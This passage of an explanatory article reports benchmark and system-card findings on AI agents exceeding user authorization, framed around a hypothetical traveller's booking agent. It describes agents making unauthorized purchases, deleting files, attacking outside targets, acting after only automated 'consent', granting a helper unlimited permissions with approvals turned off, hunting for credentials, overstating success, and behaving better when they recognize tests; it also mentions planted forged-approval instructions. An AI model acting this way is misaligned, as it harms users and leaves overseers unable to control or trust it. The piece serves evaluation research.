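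It would probably also miss the June mailbox search. The researchers count an unauthorized purchase as a financial loss, so buying the museum pass qualifies as harmful. But they count a privacy breach only when information reaches someone who isn't entitled to it. If Mara's agent reads her mail in June and tells nobody else, that doesn't meet their definition, although her permission for the search may have ended.

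More reasoning didn't reliably keep agents within their authorization. On average, they overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning could help an agent notice a limit or find a justification for ignoring it.

Some tasks contain planted malicious instructions, such as a document with a forged approval. Others contain only ordinary pressures: the proper procedure takes longer than a shortcut, or a colleague with no authority says an extra step would be fine. Surprisingly, in 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious instructions (23.5% vs. 17.6% of runs, p = 0.002).

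The gap may exist because developers train models heavily to resist planted instructions, while a helpful suggestion from a colleague doesn't look like an attack. Its size also depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of pressure, so it doesn't prove that ordinary pressure is always worse. Still, an agent's resistance to attacks is a poor guide to how it will behave when a hotel's booking page offers Mara a convenient extra.

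### Runs in which the agent asked first

In about a third of runs, the agent consulted the user before completing the task. It overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But they did not assign agents to ask or not, so this is a correlation. An agent may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to notice, and it might have respected such a limit without asking.

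In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user something. In 214 of them (68%), it asked only after it had taken a forbidden action. In the other 99, it asked something beforehand and overstepped anyway. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how well asking early works, because an agent that oversteps in its first few steps has had little chance to ask.

Asking for permission is also safer with the simulated user than it would be in practice. The simulated user refuses every forbidden action the agent proposes, while the people in Yan's experiment often approved excess actions. An agent that asked Mara about every extra might therefore buy quite a few of them, though she would have approved each one.

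### Expired instructions and conflicting settings

Zhang and colleagues sort the pressures on an agent into 14 types, two of which are especially close to the problem of outdated consent.

One test case is an instruction that has expired but still seems to apply. Suppose Mara tells her agent in March to charge work trips to her own card until her company card arrives. The company card is in her account by May, but the agent still has the old instruction in its memory and charges her own card again. Nothing in the instruction shows that it has ended, so the agent has to notice the new card and infer that the instruction no longer applies.

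The other is a conflict between two permissions from the same person. Mara's settings might let the agent pay hotels without asking, but today she wrote, "Show me the hotel before you book it." The agent should wait for her, since her message is newer and concerns this particular booking. The email draft that Claude created for Michael and Roesner came from this kind of conflict.

AuthorizationBench gives no separate overstepping rate for either type, and the overall rate of 19.2% can't be used as a substitute. Several types also started from only a few real cases, so separate rates might have reflected those cases more than the type as a whole. The benchmark can be used to test for stale consent, but there is no measure yet of how badly agents handle it.

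### The same task three times

Because a single run might go well or badly by luck, Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. The agent overstepped at least once in 175 of the 720 task-configuration pairs (24.3%).

If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the expected share would be much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.192)³ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

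If chance played no part, each agent would either always or never overstep on a given task, and the share would be 19.2%. The actual figure is much closer to this. The calculation assumes that the 30 tasks are about as difficult as the full set, which seems reasonable because agents completed a similar share of them without overstepping (75.7%, compared with 74.6% for the full set). On that assumption, agent-task pairs with any overstep had oversteps in an average of about 2.4 of their three runs.

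Whether an agent oversteps seems to depend mostly on the combination of agent and task. If Mara's agent bought a museum pass in Lisbon, it would probably do so again after a similar request, so she would have good reason to add a rule. But its good behavior on one kind of task is a less reliable guide to its behavior on another, as Yue discovered when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one. Testers therefore learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones.

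Repeating a task still has some value. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so in all three runs for only 63.6% of pairs. The second figure matters more to someone who gives an agent the same job every week.

### What happens when the request states the limits

A tester also has to decide how much to tell the agent about its limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) showed how much this choice can matter. Its test, OverEager-Gen, gives coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder with five files. Two are plainly trash. Another looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest.

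Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determine whether an agent has set off one of these traps. Before using each scenario, the researchers tested it with a cautious script and a reckless one. The cautious script had to set off fewer traps, because a scenario that catches every agent or none can't distinguish between them.

For 76 scenarios, they wrote two versions that were identical except that one included a passage headed "Scope of consent". They gave both to Claude Code, running on three different models:

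| Model | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise was statistically significant for all three models. But the researchers selected these 76 scenarios by hand, and they treat the result as an upper limit. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios that also vary the wording, the files and the number of distractions. On the full benchmark, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limits and 11.8% of those that stated them explicitly, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rates on the smaller set also varied with the random seed. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another.

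OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

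Stating limits therefore seems worthwhile, though the benefit varies a lot between tasks. Mara could add, "Only the flight and the hotel. Ask me before you buy anything else." This takes a few seconds and would settle the question of the museum pass. It also covers purchases she hasn't thought of, which a list of prohibitions would not, as the police tip showed.

The institute's results also show that an agent can ask for permission and still act without it. GPT-6 Astra often tried to get the user's consent, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which don't count as consent. In some of these cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

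A test that states the limits measures whether an agent can follow them, but Mara's request of 2 March stated very few. An agent that rarely oversteps on such a test could do so much more often in her mailbox, so it is worth finding out what the agent was told before relying on its score.

Testers also have to avoid rewarding an agent for refusing everything. *SudoBench*, a test of ten models, presents each request in two versions, and the context authorizes it in only one. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the authorized request and refuses the other. Without the context, little distinguishes the two versions, and every model passed fewer than 16% of the pairs. With information about what the user and the environment authorized, the pass rate rose to as high as 67–73%.

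### Whether the harness makes the difference

Qu and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses than between requests. In OpenHands, which they describe as asking before continuing, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

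The cause of this gap is uncertain, though the gap looks like a strong argument for harnesses that ask. The researchers had switched off approval prompts in all four products, including OpenHands, so a prompt that held up the action can't explain the difference. Their rules also sometimes flagged behavior that people found acceptable. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25, and human reviewers agreed with only 19 of those, even though the reviewers could see the rules' verdicts.

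Other tests don't confirm the ranking. In AuthorizationBench, the three harnesses had almost the same average rates, with OpenHands at 18.1% and the other two at 19.6% and 19.7%. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered its runs toward the scenarios most likely to cause overstepping. It found overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, and most often in OpenHands, at 36%. The tests used different tasks, model versions and definitions of an overstep, and any of these differences could reverse a ranking, so a user shouldn't choose a harness based on one test alone.

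### What OpenAI found in its own models

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, but left a safe way to finish every task. It ran the models with and without a written policy that specifies when to get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol is the older model:

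| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy reduced the older model's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. The newer model did slightly better without the policy than the older one did with it. So both training and a clear rule about when to ask can reduce overstepping, and the rule matters most for a model that oversteps more without it. Since users get the policy by default, the columns with the policy are closer to what they would experience.

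OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent Codex, with a simulator standing in for the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, defined as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks (0.06%) for GPT-6 Astra and 73 (0.13%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are far below those in tests designed to provoke overstepping. The monitor also flagged milder problems in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks, but many of these involved the model exaggerating its confidence or success rather than overstepping.

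The company attributes such behavior in coding mainly to models being overeager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively, assuming anything is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. Under the record for Mara's trip, by contrast, the agent refers anything not listed to her.

In one of the serious cases, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks and merge the changes once certain conditions were met. The model gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. The employee had asked for a recurring job, but nobody had consented to giving it unlimited access. Every later run of the helper inherits the excess permissions.

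Good results may not fully carry over to real use, because a model that recognizes a test may be more careful in it than in Mara's mailbox. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest effort settings. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

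A newer model can also improve overall but get worse in one respect. In OpenAI's replay of the Codex tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials. The PocketOS agent found its token through such a search. This is another reason to test a replacement model on requests like Mara's before it runs her agent.

### Tests that last minutes

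AuthorizationBench limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns, and OverEager-Gen stops a run after five or ten minutes. Mara's trip takes 46 days from her request to her return. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss failures that develop over days or repeated sessions.

AuthorizationBench places an old instruction in the agent's memory, so even a short test can show whether the agent notices signs that the instruction has expired. This method doesn't show how a permission outlasts its purpose, for instance when a token stays valid after the trip or the date of Mara's consent is lost from the agent's notes.

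*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and permissions between tasks, describes permissions that silently spread from one purpose to another. Agents that handle one task at a time avoid this only because their permissions reset between tasks. The survey adds that consent can lapse while the agent's permission stays in force, and that usually no part of the system detects this. A test that starts every run with fresh permissions can't reveal this problem.

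Testers wouldn't need to wait months, because they control the clock in a simulation. The agent could book Mara's trip on 2 March, the message about Porto could arrive on 20 March, and the simulation could then skip to June with the agent's memory and tokens intact. In one version Mara would ask for a new trip in June, and in the other she would ask for nothing. An agent would pass only if it read her mail in the first version and not in the second. Mara would be the hardest part to simulate, because by June she may have forgotten that the mailbox is connected and may approve a request to keep it connected without reading the request.
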